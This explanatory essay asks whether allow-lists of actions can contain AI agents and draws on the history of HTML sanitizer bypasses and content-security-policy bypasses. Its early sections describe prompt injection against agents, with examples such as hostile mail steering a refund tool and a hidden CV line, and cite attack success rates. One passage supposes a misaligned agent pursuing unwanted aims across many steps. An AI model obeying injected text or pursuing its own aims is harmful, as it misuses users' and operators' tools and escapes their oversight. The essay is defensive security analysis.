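# Can an allow-list of actions contain an AI agent? Lessons from HTML sanitizers and capability security

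## What does it mean to allow-list an AI agent's actions?

An allow-list names what a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. A deny-list names only what the system refuses. Developers put allow-lists on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop by calling software tools and reading the results. A company may let its agent call only four functions, run only a dozen shell commands, or connect to only two internet addresses. The damage should then be limited to what the permitted actions can do, even if the model makes a mistake or a stranger tricks it. Before AI agents existed, web developers built the same kind of list into HTML sanitizers, programs that strip dangerous markup from text that users submit to a website. Operating-system researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to limit what a program can access.

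### How an agent acts

A support agent at an online shop might have four tools, for reading incoming mail, looking up a customer, issuing a refund and sending mail. The developer describes each tool to the model in a schema, which gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and its arguments and their types. The refund tool might take an order number as text and an amount as a number.

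A customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given argument values. This first call requests the new mail, and the complaint comes back as text. The next call names the refund function and gives the kettle's order number and price. The model only produces these requests and "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The shop's code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues until it produces a final answer instead of another call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop.

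A developer can put a checker, the component that decides whether an input is permitted, between the request and its execution. The interpreter is the component that later acts on the input, such as a payment system, a browser or a command shell. But Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and a developer usually sees these calls only after they have finished. A check on individual calls in the shop's code would then come too late, though the developer can still choose whether to enable the tool.

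### Prompt injection

Anybody can write to a support address, so an agent that reads the messages may encounter prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Similarly, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's mail as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. Developers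 can mark the mail as data, or train the model to give its user's instructions priority. Both make a successful injection less likely, but neither separates instructions from data the way parameterised queries do. David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.

Better training may not fully solve this problem, because an agent's job often involves following instructions it finds along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue in a software project, finds that the issue depends on another one, and reads and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, but most users would be glad to have it. Tool documentation is also outside text that changes what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents can't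 reliably tell where text came from. The problem is worse for the support agent than for most, because the shop bought it to act on requests in strangers' mail.

Models have become much harder to mislead with prompt injection. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6 percent. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0 percent after fifteen attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. These tests differ, so their results don't form a single trend line, but the improvement is clear. Still,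 Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the web-security foundation OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". A 2 percent success rate is low for a private assistant but more worrying for a public mailbox, where an attacker can write as often as he likes. Allow-lists are meant to deal with the attacks that still succeed.

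### Where a list can be set

Allow-listing an AI agent's actions can mean quite different things, because an action has several layers and a developer can set an allow-list at any of them.

- Tool names. The model may call these functions and no others.
- Argument values. The agent may issue refunds, but only up to 50 euros and only to the card that paid. A check of this sort is per-call authorization: a decision on one concrete call with its values, where a list of tool names decides only which tools exist.
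- Command text. Coding agents often have a tool whose single argument is a whole command line, which the shell then takes apart and executes. A list at this level has to sort pieces of text in a programming language into harmless and harmful, so the checker has to read that language.
- Network destinations. The machine may open connections to these hosts only, whichever tool or program tries. The operating system or the network enforces the limit, which makes it a form of sandbox.
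- Sequences of calls. The agent may look up customers and may write to outsiders, but may not do the second after the first.

Types in a schema do little of this work. A type check will reject the word "lots" as a refund amount and accept 20,000.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) combines three of the levels in one auditing program. For each task, a model writes a plan from the user's request and the catalogue of tools, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have planted. The plan lists the tools the task needs, the argument values that the request already fixes, and any step that has to come before another. Plain code then compares every call with the plan. Shavit also sorted 69 tools by what they can do. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write something or act on the outside world,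 and one fetches web pages. The last looks like a reading tool, judging by its name, but the address it requests can carry data out, so Shavit kept it under audit.

An allow-list must be written at a level where the effect of an action is visible. Some browser agents work by clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write a policy at that level, since the same click can close a window or empty an account. They point to ceLLMate, a design that applies the rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where a purchase looks different from a page view. The right list also depends on the task. An agent that must comment on one issue needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the next request is for a summary, the agent should lose permission to write. A list that a developer fixes once for all tasks will allow more than any single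 task needs.

### Three principles from 1975

In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of these principles apply directly to agents.

Every allow-list follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which means refusing any access that isn't explicitly permitted. The principle is useful because designers of large systems make mistakes. If an allow-list omits something it should contain, the system refuses a legitimate request, somebody complains, and the developer fixes it. An omission from a deny-list lets through something the system should block, and possibly nobody notices because it never comes up in normal use. Filters against prompt injection are an example of this second failure. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases in what a model reads, since an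 attacker can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is awkward for agents, because the support agent's call to send mail looks the same whether it came from the shop's instructions or from a paragraph in a stranger's letter. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to misuse its rights.

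Under least privilege, every program runs with only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. An allow-list guarantees only that unlisted actions are denied by default. Whoever writes the list must limit it to what the job requires, and whoever places the checker must ensure that every action passes through it. An agent with forty tools on its list can use all forty, even if its job requires only a few.

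### Containment

Containment here means a limit on an agent's effects that holds whatever the model outputs. More formally, let *B* be a set of effects that the developer fixes in advance. The agent is contained within *B* if every possible sequence of model outputs, run through the checker and the tools, produces only effects in *B*. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) defines a narrower property in its glossary called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that the program cannot release it. Neither definition requires trusting the program.

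An attack success rate of 2 percent, or of zero in 129 scenarios, is useful evidence about the outputs a model tends to produce. It does not establish containment, which is a property of the checker and the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues make the related point that if a monitor correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1 percent. But containment is easy to achieve, and useless, when the allowed set is too large. An agent with unlimited access to the refund tool is contained only in the sense that it can refund no more than the balance of the shop's account. So a developer has to ask both whether the bound holds and whether the shop could survive the worst outcome it allows.

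An agent may need such a bound for three reasons. The simplest is that it makes mistakes, such as picking the wrong order or reading 20.00 as 2000. Nobody is looking for a weakness in the bound in this case, so a cap on refunds will catch many of the costly mistakes.

An agent misled by injected text is harder to bound, because somebody outside now chooses the text, can try again, and is looking for whatever harm the list happens to permit. The defender does have something to work with, which is that the bad instruction came in from outside. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A shop would not give a random correspondent the refund tool, so an agent that is reading the correspondent's mail should not have it either. (How the shop then automates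 refunds is a fair question.)

An agent may also itself pursue an aim its developer does not want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat model. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is very unlikely in the models it covers, and separately that mitigations are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment is present. Only the second claim concerns containment. The rule about dropping privileges does not help here, because outside text may not be the cause. The model can also see the whole tool menu and the result of every refused call, and it can spread a plan over many steps. Containment as defined above covers all three problems because it does not depend on why the model produced an output, whereas a defence that traces outside text covers only an agent misled by that text.

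### What a list of four tools settles

Suppose the shop has two hundred internal functions and its support agent may call only four. If the code behind those four does only what it should, the agent cannot delete an account, change a price or install a program, and no injected text will give it a tool for doing so.

The list doesn't restrict how large a refund may be, who gets it, whose record the agent may open, or where an email goes and what it contains. A refund of 20 euros for a broken kettle and one of 20,000 euros to a stranger are both calls to a permitted tool. David C suggests measuring the impact of an injection by the worst case of "giving an attacker direct access to those tools", and by that measure the refund tool alone is a problem for the shop. Limits on argument values would reduce that problem. They would help less with the mail tool, because the body of an email is free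 text and nobody can list every acceptable message.

Other harms need more than one call. An agent that is allowed to look up customers and send mail can send a customer's address to someone who should not have it. Authorized actions can cause harm in combination even when none of them looks wrong on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts this among the properties that set agents apart from plain language models.

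### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers often test defences for agents on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around this situation. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Each setting also has its own attacker goals, and the attacker's text is planted where outsiders could plausibly write, for example in an email. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Code determines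 all three by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, since an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. The attacker's goals can be reached with the same tools that the user tasks need, so an allow-list of all the tools in a setting would stop none of the attacks. Totals vary between papers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. The scores are also dated. When Shavit ran a live pilot with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence, and the attack figures in that paper come from replayed logs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

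## Why have HTML sanitizers kept letting dangerous markup through?

Most HTML sanitizers can work from an allow-list of harmless tags. Their failures have come mainly from parsing and seldom from the list. A sanitizer parses the markup, compares its structure with the list, and passes the result on as text. The visitor's browser then parses that text again and sometimes arrives at a different structure, which the sanitizer never checked.

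### Cross-site scripting

Suppose the online shop lets customers post reviews. HTML, the language of web pages, mixes text with tags in angle brackets, which can make a word bold, insert a picture or start a program written in JavaScript, called a script. The browser cannot distinguish the shop's part of a page from a customer's. If the shop copies a review containing a script into its page, every visitor's browser runs the script with the same rights as the shop's own code. The script can then copy what a visitor types, act in the visitor's name or change what the page shows. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Klein and Johns, in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), call XSS the most common class of vulnerability on the web.

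If reviews need no formatting, the shop can encode them. Encoding replaces each character with a special meaning in HTML with a code for displaying that character, so `<` becomes `&lt;`, and any tag in a review appears on the screen as the customer typed it. This does for web pages roughly what parameterised queries do for databases. But customers want bold type and links, and a webmail service has to show formatted messages from strangers. Sanitizers handle these cases by letting some tags through and removing others, so they have to work out what each part of the input will do.

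### The steps of sanitizing

A typical sanitizer handles a review in three steps, and the browser adds a fourth.

1. The sanitizer parses the review, turning the string of characters into a tree. A paragraph with a bold word in it becomes a paragraph node with a bold node underneath.
2. It walks through the tree and removes every element and attribute that the allow-list does not contain.
3. It serializes the cleaned tree, which means writing it out as text again, because a web server answers in text.
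4. The visitor's browser parses that text into a second tree and acts on it.

Let *t* be a tree that the sanitizer has cleaned, *S(t)* the text it writes for that tree, and *P(S(t))* the tree that the browser builds from the text. The sanitizer makes sure that everything in *t* is on the allow-list, but the visitor is safe only if everything in *P(S(t))* is on it too. That would follow if *P(S(t))* = *t* for every cleaned tree, but in HTML the two trees can differ.

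### How browsers repair markup

Browsers don't reject faulty HTML. So many websites break the rules that a strict browser would fail to show much of the web, and browsers therefore repair what they receive. Here somebody has put a heading for a price list in the wrong place:

```
<table><div>Prices</div><tr><td>Kettle</td></tr></table>
```

A `div` is a plain container, and a table may not directly contain one. The browser moves it out in front of the table, and also adds a table body that the writer left out. The resulting tree corresponds to this text:

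```
<div>Prices</div><table><tbody><tr><td>Kettle</td></tr></tbody></table>
```

A simpler parser that keeps the tags in the order they appear would leave the `div` inside the table. If a sanitizer used such a parser and wrote the markup back unchanged, the browser would build a different tree from the one the sanitizer approved.

Only a heading moves in this example, but other moves can matter a great deal because the meaning of characters in HTML depends on what surrounds them. For example, `<b>` starts bold type in a paragraph but is plain text inside a box for typing text. Pages can also contain drawings and mathematical formulas, written in the related languages SVG and MathML. Some tags have a different meaning inside a drawing than outside it, and certain HTML tags end the drawing they appear in. So when a browser moves or drops one element during a repair, it may parse everything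 after that point under different rules.

The second parse can differ from the first even if the same parser does both. HTML forbids a form inside another form, but some badly ordered tags still produce a tree with nested forms. If a program writes this tree out as text, the next parse ignores the inner form's opening tag and produces a different tree.

### Text that changed inside the browser

In 2006 a user complained about the print preview of a popular browser. The researcher Hasegawa investigated and found in 2007 that the browser rewrote a page's markup before previewing it. The rewriting dropped quotation marks that some attribute values needed, which let an attacker start a script. Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *mXSS attacks*, identified this seemingly isolated bug as the first case of a class they named mutation XSS, which they found in Internet Explorer, Firefox and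 Chrome.

Most of the trouble came from innerHTML, a feature that lets a page's own JavaScript read part of the page as text or replace it with new text. When a script reads innerHTML, the browser serializes its tree, and when the script writes the text back, the browser parses it again. Browsers sometimes changed the text in the process. In a harmless case that Heiderich and colleagues describe, Internet Explorer 8 put the tag names in capitals, deleted an empty attribute and replaced a character code with the character itself, none of which a reader would notice.

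The same kind of tidying could also remove the boundary between data and instructions. For example, a style rule might name a font and include an encoded quotation mark in the name. The mark is just part of the name as long as it stays encoded. Some browsers decoded it, which ended the name early, and then treated the rest of the name as instructions. The server's filter had let the mark through because it checked only the encoded version, which was harmless.

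Heiderich and colleagues sorted these attacks into seven subclasses. Only Hasegawa's, in which the browser lost the quotation marks around an attribute value, was already known. In another, the browser copied text from an attribute into the name of an unknown element. Three involved characters that page authors had safely escaped in style rules, and the last two involved character codes in the style sections of XML documents and of embedded drawings. Some of the decoding happened again at every pass, so a filter would have had to know how many times later software would handle the text.

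The filters that failed included HTML Purifier, kses, htmlLawed, Blueprint and Google Caja, all widely used, as well as AntiSamy and jSoup. Heiderich and colleagues planted working attacks in Yahoo! Mail, Rediff Mail, OpenExchange, Zimbra and Roundcube, and also list Microsoft's Hotmail as vulnerable. Webmail was affected most because it has to show strangers' HTML and let the user edit it. Opening a message often didn't run the script, because many webmail programs displayed the message without innerHTML. When the user clicked "Reply", the program copied the message into the editor through innerHTML, and the script ran.

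The number of other vulnerable websites is harder to estimate. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used innerHTML or similar functions, but a site is vulnerable only if it passes untrusted text through them, and automated tests couldn't reliably detect that.

A server-side filter had no good remedy. It would have had to simulate how every major browser rewrote HTML to recognise the dangerous text, and a blunter rule would have removed a lot of legitimate content. HTML Purifier's developers added rules for the mutations they knew about. In several cases, browser makers provided the lasting fix by changing how their browsers rewrote HTML.

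### Parser differentials

After browser makers fixed the early bugs, researchers began using the term mutation XSS for a related problem, in which the sanitizer does the first parse and the browser does only the second. This is a parser differential, meaning the checker and the interpreter derive different structures from the same input. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, starts from a formal version in which two parsers accept the same input *w* but build different trees from it. An engineer who tests each program alone may find no bugs, because the fault lies in the combination.

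Parser differentials turn up wherever one program checks input and another acts on it. Android used one program to verify the contents of an app package and a different one to unpack it. The verifier treated a length field as a number that could be negative, and the unpacker did not. With a large enough value in that field, the verifier approved one set of bytes and the phone installed another. In Zoom's chat in 2022, the server and the recipient's program counted a different number of bytes for an invalid character, so the recipient's program could read one message as two. Ali and Smith note that the Zoom case does not quite fit their starting definition, because the character was illegal. Both parsers should have rejected it, but they processed it in different ways. HTML parsers accept any input, including invalid markup, so differences of this kind can easily arise between them.

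Dangerous markup usually gets through because the sanitizer and the browser parse the same characters differently. The sanitizer parses part of the input as plain text, perhaps because it places that part inside an element that can hold only text. Plain text is always on the allow-list, so the sanitizer writes those characters back unchanged. The browser follows a rule that the sanitizer's parser lacks, and has already closed or discarded the surrounding element when it reaches them. It therefore parses the characters as tags, one of which starts a script. Nothing on the allow-list was dangerous, and the sanitizer applied the list correctly to the tree its own parser had produced.

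### Twelve million fragments

In *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, a talk about the 2024 study, Klein says he had earlier studied home-made filters that search HTML for suspicious strings, and had concluded that developers should use a sanitizer with a real HTML parser. The 2024 study was a test of whether this advice was good enough.

Klein and Johns selected 11 such sanitizers, written for Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and .NET, with more than a billion downloads in total. They then built a generator that produced 12 million different fragments of awkward HTML. Each fragment began as one of three simple snippets that call a test function and that any sanitizer should recognise. The generator then made up to 25 random additions around the snippet, using 47 tags with difficult parsing rules and common faults such as badly closed comments.

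The test system ran every fragment through every sanitizer with default settings and, where the sanitizer allowed it, again with lenient settings that permitted all the tags and attributes the generator used. If the output still contained the function call, the system loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engines behind most browsers. It loaded the output twice in each, because browsers parse whole pages differently from pieces that a script inserts later. If the function ran, the sanitizer had failed. The whole procedure took 14.5 days on a 64-core server.

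Nine of the 11 sanitizers failed, six in their default settings and three only in the lenient ones. The lenient settings allowed far more than most sites would choose, so results from them need careful interpretation. However, a typical bypass needed only one or two extra tags on the allow-list, and websites do extend their lists. AntiSamy comes with permissive sample settings based on eBay's. Klein and Johns described 16 separate bypasses in seven maintained libraries. They did not itemise the flaws in the other two that failed, which both reuse Google's abandoned Caja code.

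Some sanitizers also made harmless markup dangerous. Without any sanitizer, 855,290 of the fragments ran the test function. Counting every configuration, the total was 875,133. The additional 19,843 fragments did nothing in a browser until a sanitizer had processed them. In one case, the input contained an encoded tag, which a browser would have shown as text. The sanitizer's parsing library decoded the tag and then wrote it out without encoding it again.

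Klein also got past a sanitizer that wasn't among the 11, the one in HotCRP, which is software for managing academic conferences. It misparsed a construct that XML allows and HTML does not. Klein's own test conference shared its login data with every other conference on the same site, including several leading security conferences. An injected script could have logged a visitor out and recorded the password when the visitor signed in again.

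### Why two sanitizers held

The two that survived were sanitize-html, for JavaScript, and loofah, for Ruby. One might expect them to have the best parsers. To find out, Klein and Johns compared the tree that each sanitizer built from a fragment with the browser's tree for the same fragment. They listed the path from the root to every leaf in both trees, and divided the number of shared paths *c* by the number of different paths overall:

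similarity = *c* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *c*)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of paths in the two trees. Identical trees score 1. The measure is strict, and the two trees in the price-list example score 0 because they share no path. The browser's tree has two pieces of text, one in a `div` and one in a table cell under a table body. The simpler parser puts the first piece inside the table and leaves out the table body above the second.

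| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome | Fragments that ran, default settings | Fragments that ran, lenient settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 19 | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 22 | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| JSoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
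| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | 5,354 | not tested |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | 4,971 | not tested |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

(DOMPurify appears twice because on a server it depends on a separate parsing library, jsdom, and Klein and Johns tried two versions.)

The two sanitizers that survived, sanitize-html and loofah, parsed HTML badly. They scored 0.39 and 0.22, meaning that most of the paths in their trees did not match Chrome's. The most accurate parser belonged to rgrove/sanitize, which failed. Poor parsing did not protect a sanitizer either, since HtmlRuleSanitizer also parsed badly and failed. Sanitize-html and loofah both encoded text consistently in their output, and neither stripped encoding that was already there. All nine sanitizers that failed got at least one of these wrong.

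This can work because the sanitizer's own parser doesn't appear in the earlier safety condition, which requires everything in *P(S(t))* to be on the list. The parser determines only which *t* the sanitizer starts from. Suppose it misreads a review and treats a dangerous tag as plain text. If the sanitizer writes the tag's opening bracket as `&lt;`, the browser will treat the characters as text, whichever element it is parsing. The customer may lose some formatting or see odd characters in the review, but the parser's mistake does no further harm. Klein and Johns calculate that consistent encoding of text and attribute values would have stopped all but two of the 16 bypasses. One of the exceptions came from the older jsdom, which decoded text while writing it, and the other from a mistake in AntiSamy's logic for tags that its configuration did not mention. The rgrove/sanitize library now always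 encodes text.

The clean results for loofah and sanitize-html in this test don't prove that either library is secure. The generator started from only three snippets and produced only HTML, SVG and MathML, leaving out style sheets, where many of the 2013 attacks had worked. Loofah had no lenient settings to test. Sanitize-html has an option that allows tags described as unsafe in its documentation, but Klein and Johns left that option off.

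### Accuracy against security

None of the 11 sanitizers came close to parsing exactly as the browser does on every kind of input. Each had at least two of the five types of parsing fault that Klein and Johns defined. All of them made mistakes both with elements that may contain only text and at the border between HTML and embedded drawings or formulas.

More care would help only up to a point, because a server lacks some of the information it needs. The clearest example is the `noscript` element, which holds a message for browsers that cannot run scripts. A browser parses its content as text if scripts are switched on and as markup if they are off. A sanitizer has to use one of these interpretations, and several parsing libraries used the wrong one for this purpose, which led to four of the bypasses. The server also has no information about where in the page the website will insert the cleaned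 text, or which of the two parsing modes the browser will use there.

A sanitizer also has no information about which browser the visitor is using. Counting raw and sanitized versions together, 668,897 of the fragments ran in Chromium when a script inserted them into a page, but only 497,941 ran in Firefox. Firefox was breaking the HTML standard here by continuing to apply the rules for drawings after a tag that should have ended the drawing. As a result, some fragments that were harmless in Chromium ran in Firefox, and one of these got through HtmlSanitizer. A sanitizer that followed the standard exactly would therefore have left Firefox users exposed, but adding a special rule for Firefox would have spoiled the output for everyone else. Klein and Johns reported the fault to Mozilla and noted that it was unclear whether such a bug should be fixed in the browser or the sanitizer.

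They conclude that nobody can feasibly build a server-side sanitizer that is both accurate and secure. In the talk, Klein calls server-side sanitizing "Insecure, Broken or Both". By that standard, sanitize-html and loofah are only broken, since they stopped every attack in the test but mangled harmless input. That trade-off may be perfectly acceptable for a shop's reviews. The similarity scores come from fragments deliberately generated to be difficult, so ordinary writing presumably survives much better.

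### DOMPurify since 2014

DOMPurify is a sanitizer that does use the browser's parser. According to its documentation, Cure53's *DOMPurify*, work on it began in February 2014, the year after the mutation XSS paper, and Heiderich is one of its developers. It normally runs in the visitor's browser and uses that browser to build the first tree, so the checker and the interpreter use the same parser. On a server, it has to rely on another library's parser. The documentation warns that older versions of one such library, jsdom, can cause XSS even if DOMPurify makes no mistake, and that another, happy-dom, is not safe to use with it.

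Sharing a parser removes one source of disagreement, but the cleaned tree still usually has to be turned into text and parsed again. Launchpad's *CVE 2020-26870* explains that a 2020 bypass worked because serializing and parsing do not always return the original tree, with nested forms as the demonstration. *Helping secure DOMPurify* describes how Bentkowski published two bypasses of the library and then proposed a change that would rule out a whole class of them. Others still found more bypasses. Cure53's *Releases* record several new variations of mutation XSS in the spring of 2024, and further bypasses that depended on particular settings followed that winter.

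GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* lists 21 entries for 2026. Three concern where a website puts the cleaned text. DOMPurify's output may be safe in a paragraph but unsafe inside an element that can hold only text, because the browser parses the two differently. The library had a check for this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-0540 Detail* reports that the check left out five such elements, and OSV's *GHSA-v8jm-5vwx-cfxm* (2026) covers a sixth. The check names the elements to guard against, so it is a small deny-list inside a sanitizer that otherwise relies on allow-lists. Its omissions let dangerous text through unnoticed, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists.

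Seven entries involve a mode that cleans a live part of the page without turning it into text. This avoids the second parse but has other problems. In one case, the library took an element's name from a property that an attacker could falsify, and so treated a script as a permitted element. In others, the library or an extension the website had added removed an element from the page, but its event handlers (small scripts that respond to events such as a click or an image failing to load) could still run.

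Three more entries concern template expressions, which are placeholders in a page that some JavaScript frameworks evaluate as code. Such a framework is another interpreter, and it acts after the browser has finished parsing. DOMPurify has an option to strip the placeholders, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41239* (2026), the option worked when the website requested the result as text and failed when it requested a tree. The flaw was present from version 1.0.10 until the developers fixed it in version 3.4.0. This is a failure of complete mediation, because DOMPurify could return its output in two forms and adequately checked only one.

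Most of the remaining entries come from settings and extensions that interfere with the allow-list. For example, an extension that permitted an attribute for one element could permit it for all later input. In one entry, the library compared an attribute's name, which contained a capital letter, with a lower-case spelling in a mode that preserves capitals, so the two never matched. Fixing such faults has often taken more than one attempt. Two of the 21 titles contain the words "incomplete fix", and another entry describes a repair that made the ban on certain attributes reliable but not the matching ban on tags.

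The 21 advisories from 2026 are less serious than their number suggests. Nearly all describe attacks that need something besides hostile markup, such as an unusual mode, a custom extension, a risky place for the output or a separate flaw elsewhere in the page. Under its *Security* policy, Cure53 counts a report as a genuine bypass if hostile markup alone defeats a reasonable configuration, and as a request for hardening if the website must first have chosen a dangerous setting. In its default settings and with the newer jsdom, DOMPurify also stopped all 12 million of Klein and Johns's fragments.

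## Why did lists of harmless markup and trusted sites fail even when enforced?

A sanitizer can parse a customer's review exactly as the browser does, find only permitted markup, and still let an attack through. The markup is harmless by itself, but other code on the page uses it in a way that starts a script. Lists of trusted sites have failed for a similar reason. Many site owners give the browser a list of sites whose scripts it may run, but those sites often host something an attacker can use.

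### Script gadgets

Suppose the shop's pages show a short help text when a visitor rests the mouse on certain words. A script by the shop's own developers finds elements with a `data-help` attribute and inserts the attribute's text into the page as HTML, so that the help can contain bold type. A customer submits a review containing a `data-help` attribute. The sanitizer and the browser both parse the attribute's value as text, so the browser's tree *P(S(t))* equals the cleaned tree *t*, and there is no parser differential. The shop's script then inserts the text as HTML, and if that HTML contains a script, the script can run.

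*Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* (Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "script gadget" for legitimate JavaScript, already in the page, that turns inert markup into running code. *Memory Safety Isn't All You Need* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2026) traces the idea to memory-corruption attacks, in which attackers who could no longer insert their own code made a program run functions it already contained.

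Some gadgets are as short as the help-text script. Others are part of JavaScript frameworks that evaluate placeholders in a page as code. If the placeholder language is powerful enough, a placeholder in a customer's review can call any function on the page. Some frameworks also accept several spellings of their attribute names, so a filter that removes the usual spelling may leave another in place.

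Lekies and colleagues examined 16 popular JavaScript libraries by hand and tested the gadgets they found against common defences. Nine libraries contained a gadget that worked on markup DOMPurify had approved. Six had one that worked on the output of Google's Closure sanitizer, which removes all attributes beginning with `data-`.

To find out how common gadgets are in websites' own code, the researchers crawled the 5,000 most popular sites and the pages linked from their front pages, a total of 647,085 pages. After they merged duplicates and dropped sites that didn't respond, 4,557 domains remained. Their modified browser recorded every time page content reached a function that can run code or load something, which happened on 81.85 percent of the domains. For each such flow, they generated inert markup, placed it in the page, and counted a gadget only if a test function then ran. They confirmed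 285,894 gadgets on 906 domains, 19.88 percent of those remaining.

An attacker could not necessarily have exploited those 906 domains, because he would also have needed a way to get markup into the page, a step the researchers simulated. But 19.88 percent is a lower bound on the share of sites with gadgets, because the crawler didn't log in, click on anything or follow links beyond the first level, and the test markup was deliberately conservative.

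A shorter list of permitted markup would help somewhat. On 59.51 percent of the domains, text from a `data-` attribute reached a sensitive function, and DOMPurify allowed these attributes by default. The figure was 15.67 percent for `id` and 10 percent for `class`, both of which every sanitizer in the study allowed. Removing the gadgets is harder. Many are features that a framework's developers want to keep, and others are accidental paths through the code that nobody knew about. Lekies and colleagues thought that fixing them all might take as much work as fixing XSS itself.

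Browser makers have since designed a sanitizer as part of the browser, which the HTML standard describes in WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*. It turns a string directly into a tree and never writes the tree out again, so mutation XSS doesn't affect it unless a developer serializes the result and parses it again. Its default settings drop `data-` attributes, but the standard says of script gadgets that the sanitizer "cannot prevent these attacks", and it advises developers to examine the libraries they use.

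### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy, or CSP, is a second line of defence in case markup gets past the sanitizer. The shop's server sends the policy along with the page, and the visitor's browser enforces it. In its traditional form it is an allow-list of places from which scripts may come:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' maps.example.com
```

With this policy, the browser runs script files from the shop's own site and from a map service. It refuses script files from anywhere else, as well as inline scripts (those written directly into the page). So if a stranger's review contains a script tag that points to the stranger's server, the browser won't load the script.

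Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 100 billion web pages for such policies and found 26,011 distinct ones on 1,680,867 hosts. Of the policies meant to limit scripts, 94.68 percent did not stop an attacker who could insert markup.

Flaws in the lists explain only some of these failures. Of those policies, 87.63 percent contained the keyword `unsafe-inline` without a safeguard that would have cancelled it. The keyword permits inline scripts, so an attacker did not need a listed site. An overlapping group, 21.48 percent, allowed scripts from any address. The owners of these policies had in effect switched the protection off, often because their pages were full of inline scripts that they would otherwise have had to rewrite.

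The lists themselves were also bad. Of all 26,011 policies, 75.81 percent listed at least one site through which an attacker could run a script. The 2,437 strict policies, which had no `unsafe-inline` and no entry allowing the whole web, are a fairer test. The researchers could defeat 51.05 percent of these, and 41.65 percent listed an unsafe site.

### How a trusted site becomes unsafe

Of the 15 sites that appeared most often on the lists, 14 had an unsafe endpoint, an address whose response an attacker could exploit. For 12 of them, listing the site was enough to let an attacker bypass the policy. The other two, both for Google Analytics, allowed a bypass only if the policy also let text run as code, which about four in five policies did.

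The most common kind of unsafe endpoint was JSONP, an old technique for fetching data from another site. The requesting page names one of its functions in the address, and the other site returns a small script that passes the data to that function. An attacker who can insert a script tag can replace the function name with something else, and the browser runs the resulting script because it comes from a listed site. Weichselbaum and colleagues found JSONP endpoints on 194,908 domains. In 39 percent of cases, an attacker could run any code. In the rest, the attacker could only choose which existing function to call, which the researchers considered just as harmful in practice.

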